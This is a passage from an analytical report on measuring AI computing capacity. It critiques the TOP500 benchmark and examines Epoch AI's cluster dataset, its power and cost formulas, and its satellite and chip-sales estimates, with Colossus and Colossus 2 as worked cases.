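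| H100-equivalents at 8 bits | about 14,700 | about 2,200 | 6.7 times |

The first row is a benchmark result and the second is a theoretical peak, so they are not strictly comparable, but comparing peaks gives a similar result. Fugaku's peak is about 0.54 exaflop/s at 64 bits and 8 times higher, at 4.3, at 8 bits, while the peak of Eagle's H100s rises almost 30-fold over the same range.

The difference comes from circuits that Nvidia calls tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. A multiplier for short numbers takes up much less of the chip than one for long numbers, so designers can fit many more. AI developers buy most of the chips and want low precision, so designers have devoted the space to low-precision circuits. According to Pilz and colleagues, speeds at different precisions rose together until tensor cores arrived, and then low-precision speeds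 grew much faster. The gap is still widening. Lockwood notes that Nvidia's B200 is about as fast at 64 bits as the H100's generation, so HPL doesn't capture most of what an AI developer gains by upgrading.

The same problem affects first place. Dongarra puts LineShine's 16-bit peak at 11 exaflop/s. Eagle's 16-bit peak is about 14.5 exaflop/s, half its 8-bit peak. Eagle has roughly a quarter of LineShine's HPL speed but about 30 percent more peak speed at 16 bits, the precision developers have used for most recent AI training.

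### Why other benchmarks have not replaced HPL

Two existing tests are closer to AI work. HPL-MxP, described above, permits low-precision arithmetic. MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a particular AI model to a required quality, or how fast it runs a trained one. Pilz and colleagues say that both measure AI performance better than HPL but that few operators have adopted them.

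MLPerf is useful for comparing hardware but is a poor way to count machines. Taking part is voluntary, so a company that wants to hide the size of its clusters can stay out, just as it does with the TOP500. Those who do take part choose how many chips to use, so their results may not show a cluster's full size. MLCommons also replaces its test models as they go out of date, which makes it hard to track one measure over many years. Pilz and colleagues used MLCommons results to find machines for their dataset but judged the submissions too few for a reliable analysis of trends.

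HPL-MxP's rules are also a problem because they never specified how to treat runs at different low precisions. AIST, a Japanese research institute, ran the test on its ABCI 3.0 machine at both 16 and 8 bits, and the same computer took both sixth and tenth place. Lockwood suggests that the small group running the TOP500 has lacked the time and energy to prevent such ambiguities. The group is handing control to a section of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and the handover may bring changes. The new governing body has representatives from the United States, Japan, Europe and the Middle East but none from China, so it may do little to improve Chinese participation.

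### Why so few new machines entered in November 2026

TOP500's organizers think the number of new systems fell to a record low of 27 because growth has moved to "AI factories", according to a Network World report relayed by 翁 (2026) in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* ("All-CPU architecture: China's LineShine remains world No. 1"). They also see a move from capability systems, built for the largest single calculations, to capacity systems, which handle many jobs at once. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, similarly says AI data centers are absorbing new hardware.

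In 2025 Lockwood reported that scientific centers could not get Nvidia's Blackwell chips until the company had filled hyperscalers' orders. The only Blackwell machines he found on that November's list used eight-chip servers, while hyperscalers were installing racks of 72. A year later the fastest newcomer, South Korea's HANGANG, still used the older Hopper generation. Strohmaier, one of the list's compilers, instead attributed the scarcity of Blackwell to scientific users' unease about the chip. Lockwood's account seems more convincing, though neither offered purchasing data.

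However, most of the long decline had happened by November 2020, two years before ChatGPT set off the rush for AI chips. AI demand can explain at most the further drop from about 45 to 27.

Non-submission also explains the low number of new machines on the list better than it explains the latest drop in that number. Hyperscalers hardly ever took part, and China had already withdrawn when the list gained 45 machines in November 2025. Non-submission could account for the drop only if other operators had recently stopped submitting too, and there is no evidence of that so far.

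Purchasing cycles are a more plausible explanation for the low number of new machines. Lockwood says that scientific centers have typically bought a new machine about every five years. If all 500 machines followed that schedule, about 50 would be new on each half-yearly list, which is close to the numbers from 2020 to 2025. With only 27 new machines, many sites must have postponed replacement or stopped submitting. Chance alone would rarely produce such a low number if sites bought independently, but public budgets often fund several machines together. The Next Platform noted a similar lull in June 2024, before several American national laboratories replaced their machines. The US Department of Energy is now funding nine more large machines over several years, too few to make up for a shortage of ordinary ones.

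AI demand therefore seems the most likely main cause of the drop in 2026, probably along with the timing of budgets, but this judgment is tentative. Strohmaier said of the list's slower growth in 2025 that "we don't have proof of what is actually the reason for that". Lockwood expected any large Blackwell systems to reach the list in 2026 or 2027. If the number of new systems recovers when they do, delayed purchases will look like a better explanation than a lasting loss of interest.

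### The list as a record of scientific computing

Defenders of the TOP500 reply that it was never meant to cover all computing. Lockwood accepts that giant AI systems are missing, but argues that LineShine's entry restored the list's credibility as a ranking of machines for modeling and simulation. Atchley defends the list by pointing to what scientists do with the machines. He told ITPro that scientific programs on Frontier have also exceeded an exaflop/s, although the article doesn't give their numerical precision. The engineering firms GE and Safran used Frontier to study turbulence around a jet engine too large for any wind tunnel, and have been changing the engine's design to make it quieter.

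This is a good answer to the complaint that HPL mismeasures AI hardware, since a scientific ranking doesn't need to measure AI hardware. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that machines are missing, because the unlisted Chinese machines and those at Illinois are scientific computers too. HPL is also an imperfect guide to scientific work, as the HPCG results show. Lockwood argues that a B200 machine can be much better for science than an H100 machine with a similar HPL score, because the B200 has faster memory. The team that won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, for a tsunami warning system, found that even a program's own FLOP/s can mislead. On El Capitan's hardware, the fastest version of the team's program reached 5.2 percent of peak FLOP/s, while a slower version reached 5.5 percent.

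## How are AI clusters catalogued from public reports?

Most owners of large AI clusters don't submit them to the TOP500, so anyone counting these machines has to search press releases, news stories, research papers and official documents. The main public dataset is the one Pilz and colleagues released in April 2025, which Epoch AI now publishes as GPU Clusters. Earlier studies of supercomputer trends had relied on the TOP500 alone. A few research firms, including SemiAnalysis and Omdia, track clusters or chip shipments for paying customers, but they usually don't disclose their methods and sources.

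### Criteria for an entry

To qualify, a cluster needs chips that can accelerate AI work, all on one campus. On the day it starts operating, its peak speed must be at least 1 percent of the largest known cluster's.

Pilz and colleagues considered three other ways to define a cluster's boundary. Counting each building separately would split up machines whose fast networks run between buildings. A fixed distance, such as two or five miles, would require exact locations, which are mostly unknown. The third option was to count any set of chips able to train a large model, regardless of distance, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained models across several campuses. But this would require network details that owners almost never publish. The campus rule is workable, though it counts three campuses linked for one training run as three clusters.

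Deciding what counts as an AI chip sometimes takes judgment. The Chinese machine Sunway OceanLight has about 108,000 processors that mainly do the work of CPUs. Pilz and colleagues were unsure about it but included it because its processors can do 16-bit arithmetic and it was among the ten fastest machines of its time. Including it made OceanLight the leading AI supercomputer of June 2021. Otherwise, Summit would probably have kept the lead. LineShine, which also has no GPUs, would pose the same problem.

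Under the 1 percent rule, the entry threshold rises as the largest known cluster grows. In January 2019, when Summit led, a cluster with about 280 of Summit's chips would have qualified. By March 2025, when Colossus led, a new cluster needed the equivalent of 2,000 H100s. Summit itself, which Epoch AI rates at about 1,750 H100-equivalents, would have narrowly missed that threshold. The threshold moves because developers of leading AI models keep needing more computing capacity, so a machine that was important in 2019 would be minor six years later. Because the rule relies on the largest *known* cluster, the threshold was too low if a company secretly had a bigger one.

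Epoch AI has since replaced the moving threshold with a fixed one for clusters built after 2024. These clusters need 1,000 H100-equivalents, which was 1 percent of the leading cluster's capacity at the end of 2024. For machines from before 2017, the threshold is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The fixed rule is easier to apply, but it becomes more lenient every year relative to the leading clusters. One percent of Oracle's Abilene site would now be about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Any rise in the number of entries after 2024 would therefore partly reflect the more lenient rule.

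The threshold uses a cluster's highest peak speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits, while the growth analysis uses only 16-bit speeds. Pilz and colleagues chose 16 bits because few developers trained models at 8 bits in the early 2020s, so 8-bit speeds would overstate the practical power of some machines of that time. As with Summit, the choice of precision changes Frontier's size by a factor of two, from 7,283 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of data fields to 14,566 in the paper's table of leading machines.

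### From web pages to candidates

Much of the search for clusters was automatic. A program queried Google for consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, about 188 in all. For each window it collected up to 30 results for "AI supercomputer", 30 for "AI supercomputer cluster" and 10 or 20 for each of seven other phrases, such as "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster". This allowed up to 160 results per window, or about 30,000 in total, and the searches found more than 20,000 different pages. The short windows presumably helped keep a few famous machines from dominating the results.

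Pilz and colleagues also searched by country and year, with phrases such as "Albania AI supercomputer". They searched back to January 2016 with about a fifth of the terms, to identify the ten leading machines at the start of 2019.

The program extracted the text of each page and passed it to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. The team instructed the model to list every AI supercomputer on the page with its owner and the number and type of its chips. If a cluster had no name, the model was to write "UNNAMED" and add any details that might identify it. About 2,500 candidates remained after the team removed duplicates. For each one, the team used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find further sources on its chips, dates, location, owner and users, and to check whether several machines shared its name.

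People then checked the candidates by hand. Epoch AI's staff checked more than 500 entries again, concentrating on machines that were very large for their time, most of the Chinese machines, and outliers.

Manual checking is a reasonable safeguard against clusters that the language model garbled or invented, but it can't recover clusters that the model overlooked or that were on pages Google never returned. The search phrases also favored some hardware, since three of them named Nvidia chips (the V100, A100 and H100) and none named Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. Pilz and colleagues think this may have slightly raised their coverage of those three chips. Two analysts who read Chinese searched separately for machines in China and Hong Kong, but announcements in other languages were less likely to turn up.

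The team also added clusters from existing lists, including MLCommons results, Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, a GPU rental marketplace, and every TOP500 list from June 2014 to November 2024.

The TOP500 gives numbers of cores, not chips, so Pilz and colleagues divided a machine's accelerator cores by the number of cores in one chip. For example, the TOP500 lists 2,073,600 cores for Microsoft's Eagle, of which 1,900,800 are in the accelerators. An H100 has 132 cores as the TOP500 counts them, so Eagle has 14,400 H100s. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Azure Eagle is a Paradigm Shifting Cloud Supercomputer* (2023) gives the same number. A rougher estimate from Eagle's peak speed is about 14,700. Pilz and colleagues checked the core method on other machines with known chip counts before relying on it.

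### From 825 entries to 57

The full dataset had 825 entries, but many were unsuitable for analysis. The team removed them in five steps.

| Reason for removal | Entries removed | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Too slow (85) or unsuitable for another reason (14) | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicate | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly a single cluster on one campus | 36 | 598 |
| Less than "likely" to exist as described | 15 | 583 |
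| Planned, not yet operating | 113 | 470 |

(The third figure is slightly puzzling. Elsewhere the paper counts only 28 such entries, 20 of them unclear and 8 most likely spread over several sites.)

Of the 470 remaining clusters, 389 began operating in 2019 or later. Pilz and colleagues describe the dataset as more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Their count may include the 113 planned systems, which would raise the 389 to 502.

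The growth estimates use only the 57 clusters that ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit speed and began operating between January 2019 and March 2025. The finding that leading AI supercomputers became about 2.5 times faster each year could therefore change if the dataset is missing a very large cluster, but not if it is missing one with only a few thousand chips. The shares of each country and sector are calculated from all 470 clusters.

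Leaving out planned systems also made a large difference. Including them would have added 920,000 H100s to the 830,000 H100s and H200s in operating clusters, more than doubling the number of these chips.

### Upgrades, duplicates and doubtful reports

Each entry describes a cluster at one point in time, usually the date it began operating. If the owner later increases its speed by more than 20 percent or replaces most of its chips, Epoch AI creates a new entry. Two fields, "Builds Upon" and "Superseded by", link the old entry to the new one. For example, when xAI doubled Colossus from 100,000 chips to 200,000, the larger version needed its own entry. Anyone adding up the dataset has to exclude the older version from the date the newer one began operating, to avoid counting the first 100,000 chips twice.

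Duplicates are harder to spot, because companies announce the same cluster under different names or don't name it at all. The paper flagged an entry if there was more than a 25 percent chance that it duplicated another. Epoch AI's current threshold is 20 percent. The analysis keeps whichever entry has more information and drops the other. An entry can therefore be dropped even if it is probably a separate cluster, and some of the 92 removed entries probably were separate ones. The rule prevents double counting but makes the total somewhat too low.

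Each entry is listed as existing, planned or decommissioned. A cluster counts as existing once more than 80 percent of its chips are available for use. Owners rarely announce when this happens, so Epoch AI by default enters the first date for which it has confirmation. Pilz and colleagues expect most dates to be a few weeks to a few months late. If the delay stays about the same from year to year, it shifts the whole trend later without changing the growth rate.

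A separate "Certainty" field records how likely the cluster is to exist roughly as described. Announcements can be vague about the number of chips. Amazon once described its clusters as having "more than 4,000" A100s, and the cloud company Vultr advertised "thousands" of AMD's MI300X chips. In such cases the researchers chose a plausible number, explained it in a note and lowered the certainty if necessary. When they knew only a site's power capacity, they estimated its speed from the chips it was most likely to use. For planned systems whose chips don't exist yet, Epoch AI assumes that speed per watt will keep improving by 26% a year.

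Many details are still missing. Epoch AI's table of fields covers 482 entries and shows how many have each kind of information:

| Information | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Peak speed at any precision | 95% |
| Power capacity, reported or calculated | 88% |
| Power capacity reported by a source | 17% |
| Hardware cost, reported or calculated | 80% |
| Hardware cost reported by a source | 6% |
| Owner | 59% |

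The low figure for owners is probably due mostly to the Chinese entries, which Epoch AI publishes without names. The power and cost figures are a more serious limitation, because about four-fifths of the power values and more than nine-tenths of the costs come from formulas.

### The power formula, applied to Colossus

Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in the paper, is a good test of the formulas because its chips are unusually well documented. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, xAI began converting a former Electrolux building in Memphis, Tennessee, in April 2024. Colossus had 100,000 H100s running by early September. By February 2025 it had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s.

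The formula multiplies the chips' rated power by a factor for the other computing equipment and then by the PUE. For Colossus in March 2025:

- 200,000 chips × 700 watts = 140 MW for the chips
- 140 MW × 2.03 = 284 MW for all the computing equipment
- 284 MW × 1.10 = 313 MW for the facility

Epoch AI's current documentation uses a factor of 1.82, which gives a power requirement of 255 MW for the computing equipment and 280 MW for the facility, about 10 percent less.

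Epoch AI attributes both factors to Nvidia's specification for the DGX H100, a server with eight H100s. Nvidia rates the server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, of which the chips account for 5.6. The ratio is 1.82, so the smaller factor seems to cover only the server, although Epoch AI describes it as including network switches and storage. The larger factor, 2.03, would leave room for that equipment, so it looks like the better choice for a whole cluster.

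Judging by Frontier, however, the published data appear to use a factor of 1.82. Frontier has 37,632 AMD chips rated at 500 watts, and Pilz and colleagues assume a PUE of 1.17 for 2022. With a factor of 1.82, the result is 40.07 MW, exactly the calculated value in Epoch AI's table of fields. A factor of 2.03 would overshoot Frontier's reported power of 40 MW by 12 percent. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a single factor for every type of chip is a weakness of the method and suggest that future work use separate ones.

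The PUE values are also approximate. In 2023, specialized AI data centers in the United States averaged 1.14 and all data centers 1.43, a difference of 0.29. The team estimated the other years by subtracting this single-year difference from each year's overall average. Their assumed PUE falls from 1.31 in 2016 to 1.10 in 2025.

Pilz and colleagues checked the formula by comparing calculated and reported power for the clusters that had both, and found a correlation of 0.97. This shows that the formula estimates the clusters' relative power well. It doesn't help much in choosing the right factor, because multiplying every estimate by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged. Also, some reported figures cover only the computing equipment, while others cover the whole facility.

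Epoch AI's newer page on the site lists its IT power in February 2025 as 278 MW. This is close to the 284 MW of computing equipment in the paper's calculation and well above the 255 MW that the factor of 1.82 gives. (It is also close to 280 MW, but that figure includes cooling.) The comparison is not fully independent, because the page's values also seem to come from a formula. The page lists 139 MW for 100,000 chips and 278 MW for 200,000, which is 1,390 watts per chip both times.

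Outside figures are less precise but roughly agree. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, put the first Colossus at about 300 MW in September 2025, by which time xAI had added some 30,000 of Nvidia's GB200s. As with other GB200 announcements, that number could mean 30,000 GPUs or 60,000. Epoch AI assumes 30,000, for a total of 230,000 chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use the whole site, which its announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, describes as having more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. This supports Epoch AI's assumption, because Anthropic would probably have given a higher figure if the site had 260,000.

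An error of about 10 percent seems realistic for Colossus's estimated power. The error will be larger for clusters with less familiar hardware. Google's TPU v5p and some Chinese chips have no published power rating, and for many other clusters the number of chips is also an estimate.

### The cost formula

Owners rarely publish what they paid for a cluster. Where no reported cost exists, Pilz and colleagues start from the latest known price of the chip before the cluster began operating. The formula is:

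hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The factor of 1.64 converts the price of the chips into the price of complete servers. It is an average for servers with three older Nvidia chips, the P100, V100 and A100, whose factors ranged from 1.54 to 1.69, and does not include the H100. The next factor, 1.23, adds the network between servers, which is assumed to make up 19 percent of the final cost (1 ÷ 0.81 is about 1.23). The last factor takes off 15 percent because large buyers negotiate discounts. The three factors multiply to about 1.71, so the hardware costs about 71 percent more than the chips at list price.

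Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware of Colossus cost $7 billion. This implies a price of about $20,400 per chip ($7 billion ÷ (200,000 × 1.71)), which seems low. Elsewhere in the paper they assume $25,000 for the H800 and A800, versions of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market, and call the resulting estimate of chip numbers conservative. The formula would give $8.6 billion for Colossus at $25,000 per chip and $10.3 billion at $30,000.

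Such differences fall well within the 90 percent confidence interval that Pilz and colleagues give, which is about a factor of three in either direction. For Colossus, that would mean roughly $2.2 billion to $22 billion. The range for this machine is surely narrower, because the number and type of chips are known. A cost of $22 billion would require a list price of about $65,000 per chip.

The 15 percent discount is perhaps the weakest part of the formula. It agrees with an estimate based on remarks by Citi analysts, who implied that Microsoft paid a third less than other customers. If Microsoft and the others bought equal numbers of chips, the average discount would be about 16 percent. But government laboratories seem to get much larger discounts. Oak Ridge reportedly got close to 50 percent off the GPUs in Summit. For Frontier, the formula gives $967 million, which is more than 50 percent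 above the reported cost of $600 million ($620 million in 2025 dollars). Epoch AI uses the reported figure instead.

Most errors of this kind would not distort the growth rate, because a factor that is wrong for every cluster cancels out in comparisons between years. Mixing reported and calculated costs could distort it. Most reported costs are for public machines, which led in the early years and often came at a large discount. The later leaders are private, and their costs are mostly calculated. If the formula also overestimates what private buyers pay, part of the apparent growth in cost comes from the change of method. If its chip prices are too low, as they may be for Colossus, the growth is understated.

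The $7 billion covers chips, servers and network equipment, but not the building or its electrical and cooling systems. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the site at $10.5 billion for the same 200,000 chips. The two figures are compatible if the larger one includes construction. Pilz and colleagues cite an industry estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt for building a data center, which comes to $3.5 billion for 300 MW. Adding this to the $7 billion for hardware gives $10.5 billion, but the inputs are rough, so the exact match must be partly luck.

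### Maintenance since 2025

Epoch AI no longer actively maintains the dataset. By April 2026 it had marked the dataset as deprecated on its *GPU Clusters* page and was sending readers to its newer database of data center sites. The notice was still there in August. The page also still has an old assurance that major new clusters should generally appear within a month of their announcement. In October the documentation, Epoch AI's *Data on GPU clusters* (2025), still described the downloadable file as "refreshed daily". Neither statement is good evidence of new research, since a server can regenerate a file every day without anyone adding a cluster.

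Judging by the number of entries, little has changed. All 482 entries in the table of fields passed the filters used in the paper, compared with 470 clusters in April 2025. That is a net gain of only 12 during a period of very rapid construction. According to the Pilz and colleagues summary on Epoch AI's website, Rahman, who managed the database, has since left for MIRI, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI.

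Colossus shows how quickly an entry can go out of date. The paper's figure of 200,000 chips was right for March 2025, but by July xAI had added the newer chips, which raised the site's capacity to 276,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered its estimate to 209,000 in September, after xAI had removed some cooling equipment, and raised it back to 276,000 in November. The chips now belong to SpaceXAI, and Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic has been using them since June 2026. A dataset that adds an entry only after a major upgrade is likely to miss temporary losses of capacity or a change of user.

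The newer database only partly replaces GPU Clusters. It began with 13 of the largest AI data centers in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and examines each site in much more depth. GPU Clusters contains hundreds of smaller and older machines, including many at universities and government laboratories, so it is the better source for 2019 to early 2025. It is unsuitable for ranking the largest clusters of late 2026.

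## How do satellite images and chip sales give other estimates?

Two other methods depend much less than the cluster dataset on owners and journalists reporting each machine. The first is to look for data centers in satellite images, where a site that uses hundreds of megawatts can usually be spotted by its large outdoor cooling equipment. The second is to estimate how many chips the chip makers sold from their revenue. Epoch AI runs the main public version of each: the AI Data Centers hub (launched in November 2025) and the AI Chip Sales explorer (launched in January 2026).

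### Finding a site

The hub initially covered 13 sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites, which held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By late November, Epoch AI listed 96.

A search usually starts with a lead from a company announcement, a news story, another database or social media. The New York Times, for example, first alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. The researchers knew that some were in Madison County, so they scanned the county on Google Earth and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. The team also finds some data centers by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site, it came across Amazon and Microsoft data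 centers in the same business park.

From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for three features together: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a nearby electrical substation. Substations are harder to recognize in some countries, such as China, where they are often indoors.

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, researchers need commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters per pixel or better. They sometimes add video or thermal images from drones, which help determine whether a site is running. If cooling or power equipment is late, Epoch AI delays its estimated start date for the site until there is evidence of both.

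Permits include details that satellite images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of its generators. Builders often size the generators to cover the site's peak power, so the permit gives a useful estimate of planned capacity. This estimate is becoming less reliable at the largest sites, where backup capacity can be far below peak power. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

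Epoch AI mostly prioritizes the largest sites, but accepts smaller ones outside the United States for better geographical balance. With some exceptions, it covers only sites that start operating in 2024 or later. A planned site must already be under construction and have a significant chance of completion.

### From cooling equipment to IT power

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment is a rough measure of the power of the computers inside. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, floor area, and number and size of fans. The next step is:

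IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE then gives facility power.

At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 211.7 MW by the industry's standard factors, less than 1 percent above the model's estimate.

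That result is unusually good. Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. Where it had some other reference figure, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. The model is probably somewhat less accurate than this range suggests, because Epoch AI adjusted it using the same reference data. Further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that an IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 500 MW, that range is roughly 360 to 700 MW. Based on the product specifications, errors could reach a factor of two, because the same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it.

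Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a larger error. Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin with its model for cooling towers, which evaporate water, and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers caught the error because that was unrealistic for a building of that size, and found that the units were air-cooled condensers. They could more easily miss an error that gave a plausible number.

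The best protection against error is to compare several kinds of evidence. For Oracle's Abilene site, Epoch AI has six sources on power, including company reports and its own cooling and chip models. Their estimates range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Outside evaluations of the method are scarce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found no public baseline assessment of what satellite images can and can't show, and aims to provide one through case studies of xAI's Colossus and a data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates.

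### From IT power to computing capacity

Epoch AI sometimes knows which chips a site contains and how many. More often it guesses the type from the owner's recent purchases, assuming that chips go into use one quarter after their sale. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of the TPUv6e and TPUv7. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it would assume Nvidia's B200. To estimate the number of chips, it then divides the site's IT power by the power needed per chip, including each chip's share of server and network power.

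Guessing the wrong chip generation could put the estimate off by nearly half, even if the power figure were exact. At an overhead factor of 1.74, a B200 rated at 1,200 watts needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power. A site with 100 megawatts could run 48,000 of them, equivalent to 121,000 H100s. If the same site were filled with H100s at the same overhead, it could run 82,000.

Epoch AI's reasoning could also become circular. It infers the chips at a site partly from its estimates of who owns which chips, but it bases its estimate for xAI, and part of its estimate for Amazon, on those companies' data centers. To avoid this, it uses only the ownership estimates that don't depend on the sites.

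### Colossus 2

Colossus 2, in Memphis, is the largest AI data center in the hub by computing capacity. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent as much. xAI built Colossus 2, and SpaceXAI now owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* combines satellite and drone images with figures from SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public.

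| Date | What the images showed | What SpaceX disclosed | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 28, 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | | None operating |
| Sept. 8, 2025 | 121 chillers; gas turbines not fully connected | | |
| Oct. 19, 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | About 110,000 GB200s, 210 MW | 239 MW of IT power; 278,000 H100-equivalents |
| Jan. 13, 2026 | First array of condensers almost complete | | Unchanged |
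| Apr. 6, 2026 | First array working, second half built | 110,000 GB300s, 220 MW | 490 MW; 556,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | More cooling; roof of Building 3 half finished | At least 220,000 more GB300s, over 400 MW | 946 MW; 1,112,000 |
| Feb. 25, 2027 | (projection) | | 1,531 MW; 1,824,000 |

SpaceX disclosed the quantities, and the dates come from matching those quantities to the satellite images. Epoch AI takes the company's "compute power" to mean the power of the servers and adds 14 percent for the rest of the computing equipment, so 210 MW becomes 239 MW. Each GB200 or GB300 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so 110,000 of these chips equal 278,000 H100-equivalents.

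The power figure also shows that "GB200" here means one GPU, not a superchip with two. At 210 MW for 110,000 processors, each gets about 1.9 kilowatts, which is close to what a single B200 and its share of a server need. If each were a two-GPU superchip, each GPU would get only 955 watts, less than its rated power.

The June estimate is the least certain of those for the operating site. SpaceX described the additional 220,000 chips as the "next phase of expansion", and Epoch AI concluded from the images that this phase was complete. It calculated that the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW, both slightly below the 946 MW it lists. The differences are well within the cooling model's error, but they leave open the possibility that some of the chips were still missing. In August the latest image on the site's page dated from June 23, and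 Epoch AI still listed 946 MW in late November.

Without the filing, the method would have given an estimate roughly 18 percent below the published one. If a quarter of the chips were B200s and the rest B300s, the average chip would be rated at 1,350 watts and need about 2.35 kilowatts of IT power. Cooling for 850 MW would then support about 362,000 chips, or 914,000 H100-equivalents. Applying the factor of 1.4 gives a range of about 650,000 to 1.3 million. The images alone would have shown that Colossus 2 was one of the world's largest sites, but not that it was larger than Abilene, which Epoch AI puts at 1,019,000.

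Satellite images are more decisive when a claim is far too high. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI analyzed a satellite image and found only about 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. An error in the cooling model could hardly explain a nearly threefold gap.

Epoch AI's own forecast was also too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the site to pass one gigawatt of facility power in February 2026, but by its later figures this happened between early April and mid-June. The projection of 1,531 MW for 2027 may also be too optimistic, because the planned cooling structures would support only about 1,390 MW without additional mobile coolers.

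### What the site method misses

Small sites are the most obvious gap. Epoch AI warns that data centers under 100 MW are harder to find and together could use a significant amount of power. Journalists are less likely to write about them, and their buildings are less conspicuous.

Some large data centers are also hard to assess from satellite images. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover it. Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space. Permits help only where local governments put them online, and builders can change their plans after getting one.

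Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a building or who uses them. The power supply may also be somewhere else. Colossus 2's gas turbines, for example, are across the state border in Mississippi, so anyone who looked only at the Memphis property would have missed them.

### From revenue to chips

The second method uses chip sales, so it doesn't depend on finding buildings. Nvidia reports its revenue from data center computing products every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models based on Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated price to estimate how many were sold. It assumes that 95 to 99 percent of the revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

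Price is the hard part to estimate because Nvidia doesn't publish a price list. Epoch AI bases its estimate for the B300 on the price of its predecessor, which Nvidia mostly sells in GB200 racks of 72 chips. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or about $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. The bank HSBC puts it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of the rack price pays for network equipment, which Nvidia reports separately, and part can go to other companies that assemble the servers. Epoch AI therefore uses $33,000 to $42,000 per GB200 chip. Adding 10 to 20 percent for the B300 gives $38,000 to $49,000.

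The table behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists 541,067 B300s for the third quarter of 2025, at $43,000 each. That implies revenue of about $23.3 billion, so the calculation is:

- $23.3 billion ÷ $43,000 per chip ≈ 541,000 chips
- 5.0 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 2.53 H100-equivalents per chip
- 541,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.37 million H100-equivalents

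The estimate is far less precise than its digits imply. With the same revenue, it would be 475,000 chips at a price of $49,000 each and 612,000 at $38,000. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval is slightly wider, from 461,000 to 638,000, because the B300's share of revenue is also uncertain. Most of the uncertainty therefore seems to come from the price.

### How well the sales estimates hold up

Shipment figures from Nvidia provide a good check on Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the Blackwell generation (mainly the B200 and B300), not counting China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its overestimate for Hopper partly offsets its underestimate for Blackwell. In H100-equivalents, the model's total is 10.7 million, about 8 percent below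 Huang's total of about 11.6 million.

This check is not fully independent. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the team fixed a programming error that had made some prices too high. The corrected model gave more Hopper chips than Nvidia had apparently disclosed, so the team raised its price assumptions slightly, which left the total almost unchanged. The adjustment was reasonable, since Huang's count is better evidence than most price reports, but it makes the agreement on Hopper a weaker test of the model's accuracy than the Blackwell comparison.

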